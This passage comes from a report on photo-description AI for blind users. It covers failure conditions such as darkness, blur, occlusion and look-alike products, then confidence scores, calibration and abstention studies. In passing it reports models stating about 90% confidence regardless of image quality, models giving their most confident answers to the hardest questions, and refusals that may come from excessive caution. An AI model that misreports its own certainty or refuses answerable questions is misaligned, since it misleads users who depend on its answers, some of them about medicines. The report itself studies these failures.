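| Occlusion | Whatever is behind a hand or another object | Treat the visible part as the whole | Yes for their own hand, often not for other objects | Move the hand, try another side |
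| Object cut off by the frame | Words beyond the edge | Complete a name from the visible part | Seldom, without guidance from the app | Move back, centre the object by touch |
| Distance or odd angle | Detail in each letter, or the object's usual outline | Name the general kind of thing, miss or misread the text | Distance often, angle sometimes | Move closer, turn the object |
| Curved or reflective surface | Text that runs round the side or sits under a reflection | Read part of the text and leave out the rest | Yes for a curve, by touch | Turn the object between photos |
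| Clutter | Which object the question is about | Describe the wrong object, or infer it from the surroundings | Often, by touch | Put one item on a bare surface |
| Look-alike products | Often nothing, but only a small detail tells them apart | Get the category right and the variety wrong | No, if they feel the same | Use a barcode, talking label or tactile mark |
| Small text and numbers | The strokes that separate a 6 from an 8 | Give a plausible value | Only if the value is implausible | Photograph that line close up |

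Fixing one problem with a photo can cause another. Moving back gets the whole label into the frame but makes the print smaller. Taking one photo of the whole pack and another of the important line avoids this. A flash fixes darkness but can cause glare on foil or glossy card, which using a room lamp instead may avoid.

#### Low light and glare

In the dark, less light reaches the camera's sensor, and the sensor's random noise makes up more of the picture. In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) simulated both effects on 3,911 views of home interiors. They made five darker versions of each view, ranging from a quarter of the original light to 1/512 of it. Then they asked models multiple-choice questions, such as whether there was a cushion in the room or what colour something was.

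Every model became less accurate as the pictures darkened. At the darkest level, some did worse than GPT-4 did when given only the question. In the darkest pictures, one small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, answered "black" to 88% of colour questions, although black was correct for only 15%. It also missed 89% of the objects present, but reported an absent object only 5% of the time.

If an object is present half the time, those rates mean that the model's "yes" is right 68% of the time and its "no" only 52% of the time. So a user who asks whether there is a cup on the table in a very dark room learns almost nothing from a "no".

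Brightening the picture with software improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the three milder ones, so it is not a dependable remedy. A lamp is a better choice because it gives the camera more light to record, while software has to work with what the camera has already captured.

Newer models still have trouble recognising that a night photo is bad. *NightIQA* (2026) tested 22 systems, including GPT-5 Mini and several Gemini models, on questions about night photos. Most general-purpose models were best at questions about what was in the scene and worst at naming technical faults such as colour noise or uneven exposure. An app built on such a model might describe a dark kitchen fairly well but fail to tell a blind user that the photo is too dark to trust. Training can help. A small model that the researchers trained for this answered 78% of the questions about faults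 correctly.

Glare from a bright reflection drives part of the camera sensor to its maximum, so every point in that part of the photo looks equally white and no software can recover the letters underneath. Its effect on product photos is hard to measure. In the VizWiz test, only 12 of the 1,130 faulty photos had bad lighting or an obstruction as their only problem, too few to analyse.

#### Blur and bad framing

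Blur spreads each stroke of a letter into its neighbours, so thin strokes disappear before thick ones. The brand name on a can may still be readable when the description of its contents is not. One blurred VizWiz photo showed a can of Great Value kidney beans, which only GPT-4.1 identified. Gemini misidentified it as sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chilli. A blind user could not have told from the wording of these answers that the photo was blurred.

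Milder blur causes fewer errors. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) slightly blurred 100 photos that two small models had both gotten right, and each model then got three wrong.

When the frame cuts off part of a name, a model can often guess the rest, but it can also guess wrong. GPT-4.1 and Gemini both recognised a bag of Tide Pods from parts of the two words. In a photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero where "Zero" was visible but "Sprite" was not, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models called it Pepsi. Small camera movements can change the result. None of the four models identified a blurred, sideways box of the medicine Mucinex when half of the "M" was out of frame, but three did in a second photo, also blurred and sideways, that showed the whole "M".

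A blind user often can't tell that a photo has a fault. Survey respondents rated how well their tools helped them assess each kind of fault, where 2 meant "very little" and 3 meant "somewhat". The ratings were about 2.7 for framing and blur, 2.4 for lighting, 2.2 for distance and 2.1 for a badly placed hand. Even after an app rejected a photo, only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why. One wrote that it was "tough to figure out sometimes if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue".

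App guidance helps some people. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view, but 27 respondents had negative or mixed experiences with the beeps and only 14 commented positively. Some found it hard to make small adjustments with a steady hand. Others said the app prompted them to get the whole object into view when they wanted only a small part. Be My AI comments on a photo after the user takes it, and 26 of the 47 people who discussed this feature liked it. Others wanted to know how to fix the photo, not just that it was poor.

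#### Occlusion

People fill in the hidden parts of objects with little effort, and even infants do it. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether multimodal models can do the same. They added realistic objects to photos, so they knew what lay behind each one, and put 4,588 questions to 22 models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62%, compared with 90% for people and 35% for random guessing.

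The simplest task, and the one that matters most to someone who can't see the photo, was to say whether a named object was partly hidden. People were right 97% of the time and the best model 77%, while many models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most models tended to answer "no". A user therefore can't rely on a model's answer to "Is anything blocking the label?"

Models also became worse at working out what the whole object looked like as more of it was hidden. Their average accuracy fell from 57% when less than a fifth of the object was covered to 37% when at least two-fifths was. Guessing would have given 25%. Extra reasoning before answering raised three models' overall scores by about five points each. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) found a similar pattern in robot-control models, which generally failed more tasks as the blockage grew.

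Some errors on partly covered scenes aren't caused by the covering. *CAPTURe* (2025) tested models on counting objects, some of them hidden. On real photos, the models' errors were about seven times as large as people's. But the models also counted badly when every object was visible, and hiding some objects added only about six percentage points to their average error.

#### Distance, angle and curved labels

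Each letter of distant text covers only a few pixels, and asking the tool more questions cannot recover detail that the camera did not record. One diary participant photographed a bulletin board in her office break room. The app correctly reported flyers, notices and a map but could not read the text, which was the part she needed. This failure was fairly safe because she knew what was missing and could move closer.

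An unusual angle hides the outline that a model usually uses to recognise an object. In an extreme case from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), older image classifiers labelled photos of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. A rotated product is a milder case, and the VizWiz results suggest that GPT-4.1 handles it fairly well.

Granquist and colleagues, cited in the diary study, found that Seeing AI and another reading aid, OrCam, read 100% of the words in flat print such as magazines but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. But when the photos were good, GPT-4.1 identified 98.8% of the products with rounded labels, no worse than its result for other products.

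Part of the difference probably comes from progress, since Granquist and colleagues tested older tools, but the tasks also differ. A model can identify a can of soup from a few large words on the front. To read a pill bottle, it needs to see small print that continues round the side, which one photo can't fully capture. A curved label is therefore a minor problem for someone who wants to know what a can contains, but a serious one for someone who wants the full instructions. The user can feel the curve, though, and knows to turn the bottle.

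#### Clutter, look-alikes and small print

Clutter makes it unclear which object the user means, and the surroundings can mislead the model. *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that older classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, because these pairs often appear together in photos. Today's models are much better, but the VizWiz test doesn't measure how well they handle clutter. The researchers left out photos with more than one product, so the test's accuracy figures may be too high for a crowded kitchen shelf.

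Look-alike products can cause errors even in a good photo. Survey respondents said apps had mistaken garlic powder for turmeric and frozen shrimp for frozen chicken. An app told one respondent that canned pears were canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband was severely allergic. Users can't tell cans of the same shape apart by touch, and the wrong answer sounds reasonable because it is nearly right.

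The two boxes of tablets combine this problem with small print, because a 1 and a 2 differ by only a few strokes. A close-up of the printed strength gives the model more detail, but the woman first has to know which side of the carton it is on.

### Can people foresee these failures?

People would have less need to learn a list of conditions if they could sense which photos will fool a tool. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, ran five experiments to test whether people with no special training can do this. The experiments used ordinary, unedited photos that fool many image classifiers. For example, a classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

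In the first experiment in *When will AI misclassify?*, participants accurately predicted which photos machines would misclassify. In the next three, they could also predict which wrong label a machine would give, so they weren't only noticing that an object looked unusual. Participants in these four experiments chose between two options, which is easier than the task in daily life. The fifth experiment instead showed photos one at a time in a continuous stream, and participants could still anticipate the errors. The paper concludes that ordinary people can sense how hard a photo is to classify.

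The VizWiz results partly agree with this. GPT-4.1 made far more errors on the photos that crowdworkers had marked as faulty, and the crowdworkers had judged them without knowing how any model would do. Blind users' beliefs about which faults harm captions are also roughly right. Survey respondents thought that bad framing and blur did the most harm and rotation the least. GPT-4.1 did worst on blurred photos, somewhat better on badly framed ones and best on rotated ones.

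But a user who knows which photos are harder may still not know how often the tool will fail. Most of the crowdworkers could describe every one of the faulty photos in the test, but GPT-4.1 got a quarter of them wrong. A sighted person who assumes the app can read whatever they can will trust it too much. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) report from their earlier work that people tend to assume an AI reaches decisions as they would. This assumption is probably most misleading for occlusion, because people recognize partly hidden objects so easily.

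Darkness can lead to the opposite mistake, because someone who can barely make out a room may wrongly assume that the tool can't either. Park and colleagues also asked open-ended questions about homes with the light cut to less than 1% of the original. People's scores fell from 85% to 51%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 75% to 67%. But some of GPT-4o's correct answers in the dark may be guesses based on what homes usually contain, which are least useful when something is out of place.

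People are also worse at guessing a machine's label for images that do not resemble anything. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people could often pick the label a machine gave to images designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested the same idea on images that looked like television static, and people's choices agreed with the machines' only as often as chance would predict. Few phone users will photograph anything like that, but the result suggests that people succeed when they can see a resemblance, such as that between a straw umbrella and a broom.

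The people in all of these experiments could see the image. A blind user has to predict failure from the circumstances, such as the time of day, the feel of the packaging or what else is on the table. The experiments also used classifiers that choose one label for a picture, whereas an app that reads text can fail on a photo that looks easy. Even a sighted person would have little reason to expect the app to read 100 mg from a sharp, well-lit photo of the 200 mg carton.

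## Confidence scores, stated doubt and refusals to answer

Even a sharp, well-lit photo can produce a wrong answer, so the woman with the tablets can't judge every answer by the conditions in which she took it. It would help her more if the tool flagged the particular answers that are doubtful. Software can estimate how doubtful an answer is in several ways, and some separate right answers from wrong ones much better than others.

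### Where a sign of doubt comes from

An object recogniser computes a score for every label on its list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. For the tablets, it might assign 70% to "100 mg" and 30% to "200 mg", and report "100 mg". The simplest measure of confidence is the top probability, here 70%.

Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If one label has 100%, the entropy is 0. Two labels at 50% each give an entropy of 1 bit. One label at 50% and fifty others at 1% each give 3.8 bits, although the top probability is still 50%. The difference can matter to the user because an even split between two strengths suggests that a better photo of the digits would show which is correct, while fifty alternatives at 1% each suggest that the photo shows very little.

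A multimodal model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The average probability of the tokens it wrote, called the mean token probability, is a common form of internal confidence. Suppose the model writes "This is the 200 mg box" and every word has a probability of 99% except "200", which has 55%. The average is 92%, which hides the low probability of the only word that matters. A developer can avoid this by averaging over the answer "200" alone.

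Token probabilities also depend on how many ways there are to phrase something, so each word in a caption can have a modest probability even when the content is right. In tests by Erol, a small model gave most of its image captions a confidence between 37% and 63%, although 92% of them passed a lenient accuracy test.

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, but the number in the reply is generated text like the rest. The model writes "90" because that is a likely thing to write at that point, and the figure may not match the probabilities behind the answer.

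Finally, software can put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. If eight replies out of ten are "200 mg", agreement is 80%. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) describes refinements such as grouping replies that mean the same thing, or varying the input slightly each time. All these methods need extra computing for every question, and they miss consistent errors. A model that always reads a smudged 1 as a 2 will give the same wrong answer every time, so asking a different model may be more useful.

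### From a score to "don't know"

A tool can use any of these scores to decide whether to answer, abstaining when the score is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%. In the example above, a tool that averages over the whole sentence gets 92% and answers "200 mg", while one that scores only the number gets 55% and replies, "I can't make out the strength."

Raising the threshold stops more wrong answers but also more right ones. The developer usually has to choose one threshold for everybody, and a threshold that is sensible for a can of soup lets through far too many errors for tablets.

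### Calibration and error detection

Suppose two tools label the same 100 images, and each gets 90 right. The first attaches a confidence of 90% to every label. The second attaches 99% to 85 labels, of which 84 are right, and 40% to the other 15, of which 6 are right. Both are well calibrated. But the first tool's scores don't help a user find its ten errors, while a user of the second can find nine of its ten by checking the 15 low-confidence labels.

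| | Constant tool | Varying tool |
|---|---|---|
| Labels at each confidence | 100 at 90% | 85 at 99%, 15 at 40% |
| Right labels | 90 of 100 | 84 of 85, 6 of 15 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.15 percentage points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Errors found by 15 well-chosen checks | 1.5 on average | 9 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts outputs into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs n in each bin out of a total of N:

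ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

For the varying tool, this is 0.85 × |98.8% − 99%| + 0.15 × |40% − 40%|, or about 0.15 percentage points. The constant tool's gap is zero, so it is slightly better by this measure.

AUROC measures error detection as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The varying tool has 90 right labels and 10 wrong ones, which makes 900 pairs. The right label has higher confidence in 84 × 9 = 756 pairs, and 138 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (756 + 69)/900, or about 0.92. Every pair is a tie for the constant tool, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

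If the user's break-even error rate is 5%, she has to check all 100 labels from the constant tool, because each has a 10% chance of being wrong. With the varying tool, she can accept the 85 confident labels, whose error rate is 1.2%, and check only the other 15. For tablets, though, even 1.2% is far above the break-even rate, so she should check every label from either tool.

AUROC is also limited, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the varying tool gave scores of 52% and 51% instead of 99% and 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.92, but users couldn't tell from the scores how often to expect an error.

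### Small models on damaged photos

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared models' stated and internal confidence on photos like those taken with a shaky hand or in a dim room. The July study asked two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, to name the dish in each of 100 food photos from four options. Ferdous used software to damage the photos in six ways (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking followed by enlarging), each at three levels. With the original photos, that made 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models.

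Qwen was at least 87% accurate in every condition except severe low light, which cut brightness to 15% of the original and added noise. Its accuracy there fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions.

| Condition (Qwen) | Accuracy | Wrong answers, out of about 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
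|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 99% | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence, measured by mean token probability, detected Qwen's errors well in most conditions. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.99 in every condition with errors to detect except severe low light, where it fell to 0.62. Accuracy dropped by 0.77 there, but average confidence dropped by only 0.06, so a confidence threshold that worked on ordinary photos would have let most of the wrong answers through.

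Ferdous tried three prompts on five photos each, and SmolVLM gave a confidence figure in only one of the 15 attempts. Its internal confidence was a weaker guide than Qwen's. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.96 in most conditions and 0.54 in severe low light, where accuracy fell from 97% to 42%.

Some of the high AUROCs are based on very few errors. Qwen made one mistake on the original photos, so its AUROC of 0.92 means only that 92% of its right answers scored higher than that mistake. Another hundred photos could easily give a different result. Outside severe low light, Qwen made about 65 mistakes across 18 conditions, and many may involve the same few dishes, because every condition used the same 100 photos.

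The sharp drop in accuracy in low light is also less certain than it looks. A follow-up study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tested the same model on the same kind of damage, and the model got 60% right in severe low light, compared with 22% in the earlier study. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since the follow-up deliberately accepted correct answers that ignored the requested format. Both studies simulated the damage and used only multiple-choice questions about food, which are much easier than reading small print.

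A larger experiment found the same pattern in fog. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog or clear-ocean water to as many as 1,000 photos and asked five small models to identify an object inside a red box. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clear photos, 74% at 16 metres' visibility and 25% at 4 metres, which is the same as guessing. Its stated confidence fell from 95% to 90%.

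Internal confidence again separated right answers from wrong ones until the photos became very murky. For the same model, the AUROC was 0.98 at 63 metres, 0.89 at 16 metres and 0.53 at 2 metres. In the murkier photos, three of the models were right only 45% to 50% of the time when their internal confidence was at least 90%. The exception was SmolVLM2, whose internal confidence fell along with its accuracy but was low even on clear photos.

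Fauzan and Surya also showed the models a plain grey image containing only the red box. Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence in its answers was still 90%. Asking it to give a low number if the image was unclear did not help either. With that instruction, its stated confidence was 96% in the thickest fog.

### Rescaling the score, or checking the photo first

Temperature scaling is a standard fix for overconfidence. It divides a model's scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. For a single confidence figure, this is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/T. A T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it further from 50%.

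Ferdous applied temperature scaling to Qwen's stated confidence. On the original photos, stated confidence was about 90% and accuracy was 99%, so the confidence was slightly too low. The best temperature, T, was 0.5, which squares the odds, turning 9 to 1 (90%) into 81 to 1 (98.8%). This reduced the calibration error on the original photos from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, accuracy was 22%, but the same formula raised confidence from 87% to about 98%, increasing the calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756.

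Fitting T to dark photos would have lowered the scores on those photos, but it couldn't have shown which answers were wrong. Rescaling never changes the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that had the same confidence as a right one still does, and the AUROC stays the same. The software would also have to detect that a photo was dark before choosing the right T, and if it can do that, it could just as well request another photo.

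Ferdous therefore recommends an image-quality test that runs before the model, as do Fauzan and Surya. Such a test can measure brightness, contrast or sharpness directly from the pixels, without relying on the model's confidence. It should easily catch a photo with 15% of its normal brightness, but neither study tried such a test.

The image-quality test would need careful tuning. GPT-4.1 correctly identified about three-quarters of the products in faulty VizWiz photos, so an app that rejected every faulty photo would discard about three right answers for each wrong one. A score for the whole photo can also miss a small patch of glare over the digits, much as Jayaraman's page-wide quality score missed single garbled drug names. The test will also accept a clear photo that shows the wrong side of the box.

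### Bigger models and special training

The follow-up by Ferdous tested whether a larger model gives better confidence signals. It compared versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, both stored in a compressed 4-bit format. The average AUROC of internal confidence was 0.80 for the small model and 0.98 for the large one, while that of stated confidence was 0.61 and 0.69. The larger model's probabilities were therefore an excellent guide to its errors, but a user would have learned little by asking it how sure it was.

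Ferdous also set a threshold at which each model answered 90% of the original photos, and applied it unchanged to damaged ones.

| Model | Photos | Share answered | Right among answered | Wrong answers as share of all photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Original | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| | Severe low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| | Severe glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7 billion parameters | Original | 90% | 100% | 0% |
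| | Severe low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| | Severe glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

As a user would want, the large model answered fewer questions as the photos got worse, and all 39 answers it gave were correct. But that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, which is much too high for medicines.

Compressing the small model from its usual 16-bit format to 4 bits lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but reduced the AUROC of its internal confidence from 0.95 to 0.80. Developers often compress models to fit them on phones, so an app could remain about as accurate after an update while its confidence became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The uncompressed small model was a real example of the constant tool. Its stated confidence had a lower calibration error than its internal confidence (0.011 against 0.053) but a much lower AUROC (0.56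 against 0.95).

A model's size does not guarantee a useful internal confidence score. Erol tested a newer Qwen model, also with 7 billion parameters and 4-bit compression, on 2,000 open questions about everyday photos. Its average internal confidence was 0.999 and every answer scored at least 0.9, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. Erol notes that short answers may push token probabilities towards 1 whether or not they are correct. Tiny differences between scores near 1 might still separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration error does not measure this. However, an ordinary threshold such as 80% or 90% would have accepted every answer.

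Internal confidence is not always a better signal than stated confidence. In the fog experiment, the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 95% to 61%, while its internal confidence fell only from 100% to 84%. A developer would have to test both signals on each new model.

Xiao and colleagues tried to improve stated confidence through training. Their method makes the model describe the picture, state its confidence in that description (v), reason about the question, and state a separate confidence in the reasoning (r). The software combines the two into 2vr/(v + r), which stays close to the lower figure. If v is 20% and r is 90%, the result is 33%, while an ordinary average is 55%. This suits perception tools because sound reasoning from a misread label still gives a wrong answer.

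The difficulty is that nobody has marked which of the model's descriptions are correct. The training software estimates this by hiding 80% of the picture and measuring how much the model's word probabilities change. If they barely change, the description probably came from general expectations, not from the picture. The software also measures the entropy of the words in the description. The visual certainty score is

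S = log D − log H

where D is the change caused by hiding the picture and H is the average entropy. The score is high when the words depend strongly on the picture and the model has few close alternatives to them. Training then rewards the model for stating a visual confidence in line with this score, for giving right answers, and for an overall confidence that matches whether the answer is right.

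Training cut Qwen3-VL-4B's average calibration error on 13 tests from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76. The best competing training method reached an error of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.69. When Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of maths problems, the original model's average confidence was still 70%, while the trained model's was 22%. So training can tie stated confidence to the picture. However, most of the tests were maths and logic problems with diagrams, and a missing picture is a much more obvious fault than a blurred digit.

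### What is known about commercial models

Researchers usually can't see the token probabilities of large commercial models, so they often have to rely on the confidence the models state in their answers. A 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues, cited by Ferdous, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on photos with added noise, blur and compression. The models were overconfident throughout, and their calibration got worse as the damage increased. All three models are now several generations old.

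*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It asked models that take text, pictures and sound to label their confidence as low, medium or high. With clean inputs, four of these models gave a "high" label to 17% of their wrong answers on average. Users need that share to fall when inputs are damaged, but it rose to 32% when the researchers corrupted all the inputs together. Calibration error also rose, from 5.8 to 10.5 percentage points. The test changed more than the picture, so it doesn't show what blur alone would do.

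Commercial models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *VB* (2026), a test from March of whether models can tell what is visible in photos, allows them to abstain. Out of 300 items, GPT-5 abstained on 78, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14. GPT-5 scored 0.625 overall, compared with 0.727 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the scoring gives partial credit for abstaining. A user who switches apps may therefore get far more or far fewer refusals without a corresponding change in the quality of the answers.

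A count of refusals doesn't show whether a model declined the right questions. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on steering models towards abstaining, uses a stricter measure called dual accuracy. It pairs a question the model can answer from the picture with a similar one it can't. The model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second, so a model that always or never refuses scores zero.

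### Declining to answer when the picture is not enough

In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed visually impaired people about their use of AI. They then tested twelve models on five tasks based on the problems people described, including reading Braille and recognising assistive devices. For some questions, the picture or video did not contain enough information for a reliable answer, so the right response was to decline.

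Karamolegkou and colleagues list hallucinations among the models' limitations. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that the models repeatedly gave their most confident answers to the hardest questions, even when the material was insufficient (*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, 2026). The researchers' paper appeared in July 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

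Søgaard wants tools to signal uncertainty early enough for the user to act on it. A photo app, for example, could suggest a new picture or a better question before the user decides.

A prompt can also invite the model to abstain, and the wording of the invitation can greatly affect how often it does. Fauzan and Surya gave their models an extra option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose this option for 85% of the photos. Without an option to abstain, it would have been right 38% of the time. When the option was just "I don't know", it abstained on 53%. Three other models also abstained on most photos at that distance with either wording. But SmolVLM2 chose the longer option for 96% of clear photos, so its refusals were almost useless as a sign that a photo was unclear.

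The form of the question mattered even more. When asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the object inside the red box a car?", the four models that were confident on clear photos abstained at most 10% of the time at 8 metres, even with the longer option available. In the thickest fog, they answered "no" to almost everything. So the woman would probably do better to ask "What strength is on this box, or is the photo too unclear to tell?" than "Is this the 200 mg box?" The evidence for this comes from small models tested in artificial fog, but changing the question takes her no extra time.

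A model may also respond differently when the user asks only whether the photo is good enough. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) tests this with unedited photos that lack the evidence needed for an answer. It measures how often a model declines when asked the question directly, and how often it correctly answers "no" when asked whether the photo contains enough evidence. These are different abilities, and a test of one may be a misleading guide to the other. A phone user normally relies on the model to decline without being asked whether the photo is good enough.

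### What the user can infer

A high internal score is good evidence that an answer is right only in conditions where someone has measured how often high-scoring answers are right. In Ferdous's tests, the score was usually informative on blurred or compressed photos, but in dense fog an answer with a score above 90% was about as likely to be wrong as right. If the woman doesn't know whether the light is on, she can't rely on a high score. A high confidence figure stated in the answer is even weaker evidence, since several models stated about 90% for nearly everything.

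A low score is a reason to take another photo or check, but not to assume the opposite of the answer. In the two-tool example, 6 of the 15 labels at 40% were right. A low stated figure may also be more informative than a high one from the same model. In the fog, Qwen3-VL-4B's average stated confidence fell to 61%, while its accuracy was 31%. The stated figure was still too high, but the drop was a real warning that the model's answers were unreliable.

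A hedge such as "it appears to be 200 mg" still gives an answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests whether models abstain on questions about videos, counts a reply as an answer if it expresses doubt but commits to a choice. The user should probably do the same. If an app writes "appears to be" in every reply, the phrase carries no information. A hedge that identifies a specific problem, such as "the last digit is partly cut off", is more useful because the user can move the phone and try again.

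How strongly a refusal suggests that the photo lacks the answer depends on how often the tool refuses questions it could answer. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, about 12% of questions had no definite answer in the photo. Suppose an app declines 15% of those questions and 2% of the ones it could answer. Then only about half of its refusals involve photos that lack the answer. The rest may come from excessive caution or a rule about sensitive content, and rewording the question might work.

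With the same figures, hearing an answer lowers the chance that the photo lacked the evidence only from 12% to 11%. If the app instead declined 90% of the unanswerable questions, an answer would lower that chance to about 1.4%. Even then, the woman would know only that the strength was probably readable in her photo, and the app could still have misread it.

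## How people respond when a tool shows its confidence

A confidence figure can separate right answers from wrong ones without helping the person who hears it. It helps only if it improves her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell which answers are right, rather than just making her more or less willing to accept answers in general. Experiments have found both effects, but few involved blind people, and many used puzzles or forecasts instead of photos.

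### Captions that did not fit

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind people 14 tweets with pictures that Microsoft software had captioned. Four of the captions were completely wrong and four left out something important. The researchers warned participants that captions could be wrong, and the captions included phrases such as "I'm 98% sure that's".

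Participants believed many of the wrong captions and invented details to make them fit. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began with a statement of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman supposed that the skateboarder was elderly, which would explain the tweet. She had told the researchers that she trusted captions only 50% and had her daughter check pictures before she shared them. But she said she would probably have retweeted this one as a photo of a skateboarder.

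The researchers then ran an online test of caption wording with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each person heard ten tweets with captions in one of four styles. The captions gave either the chance of being right or the chance of being wrong, as a percentage or in words. For example, one person might hear that there was an 80% chance the picture showed a cat on a counter, while another might hear that it showed a cat on a counter, with a 20% chance that the caption was wrong.

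Percentages and words had about the same effect, but mentioning the chance of error lowered trust in captions that clashed with their tweets. People who heard about the chance of error rated their trust in these captions at 1.8 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.0 for the others. They also found them less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). When the caption suited the tweet, their trust was no lower and they found it slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8), so the wording did not make them suspicious of every caption. The level of confidence mattered much less, with trust averaging 2.0 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones.

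These differences in ratings are small, and MacLeod and colleagues did not observe what people would do. Two of the wordings also differed in bluntness, which may explain part of the effect. The least certain captions began "I'm only sort of confident" in one version and "I have absolutely no idea" in the other.

A caption can suit its tweet and still be wrong. One caption described a bear swimming, which suited a tweet about wildlife photography, but the photo showed two otters. A warning that makes people think about plausibility may help them notice a caption that doesn't fit its tweet, such as the skateboarder, but it won't help them notice plausible errors, such as the bear or a misread tablet strength.

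### Following the score without deciding better

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict others' incomes with help from a model. The display showed the model's confidence as the number of times out of 10 it would be right. People accepted high-confidence predictions more often than low-confidence ones, but seeing the model's confidence did not make their decisions more accurate.

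The reason was that people did poorly on the same cases as the model. Suppose a model gives low confidence to 20 cases and gets 11 of them right. If a person working alone would also get 11 right, rejecting all 20 predictions changes which cases are wrong but not how many. A low score is useful only when the person has a more accurate source to fall back on. A blind user's own guess about a label is seldom more accurate, but she may have a neighbour who can easily read a box that is difficult for the app.

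The format of the score also matters. Cao and colleagues asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin marks were cancerous. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. They received no feedback. One group saw no confidence information, a second saw the model's raw percentage and a third saw a calibrated percentage. A fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, for example that out of 100 similar cases the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

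When people disagreed with the AI, those who saw its confidence as a frequency were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was higher. Switching was unrelated to confidence among people who saw either kind of percentage. But people who saw frequencies did not report understanding the information any better.

None of the confidence formats reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence display, 12 of 24 with raw percentages, 14 of 23 with calibrated percentages and 12 of 21 with frequencies. These numbers are too small to rank the formats. The AI also made only three errors, and its raw confidence in two of them was 94% and 82%, so a person who followed the score would have had little reason to doubt those answers.

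The frequency format also helped when the AI agreed with a participant's wrong answer. People without a confidence display became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who saw frequencies became 2.5 points less confident. This could matter when a user guesses what she is holding and asks the app to confirm it.

Overall, participants were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing the AI's answer, but the AI alone was right 80% of the time. They improved by following the AI more often, but they didn't become good at judging when to follow it.

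### Learning what a number means

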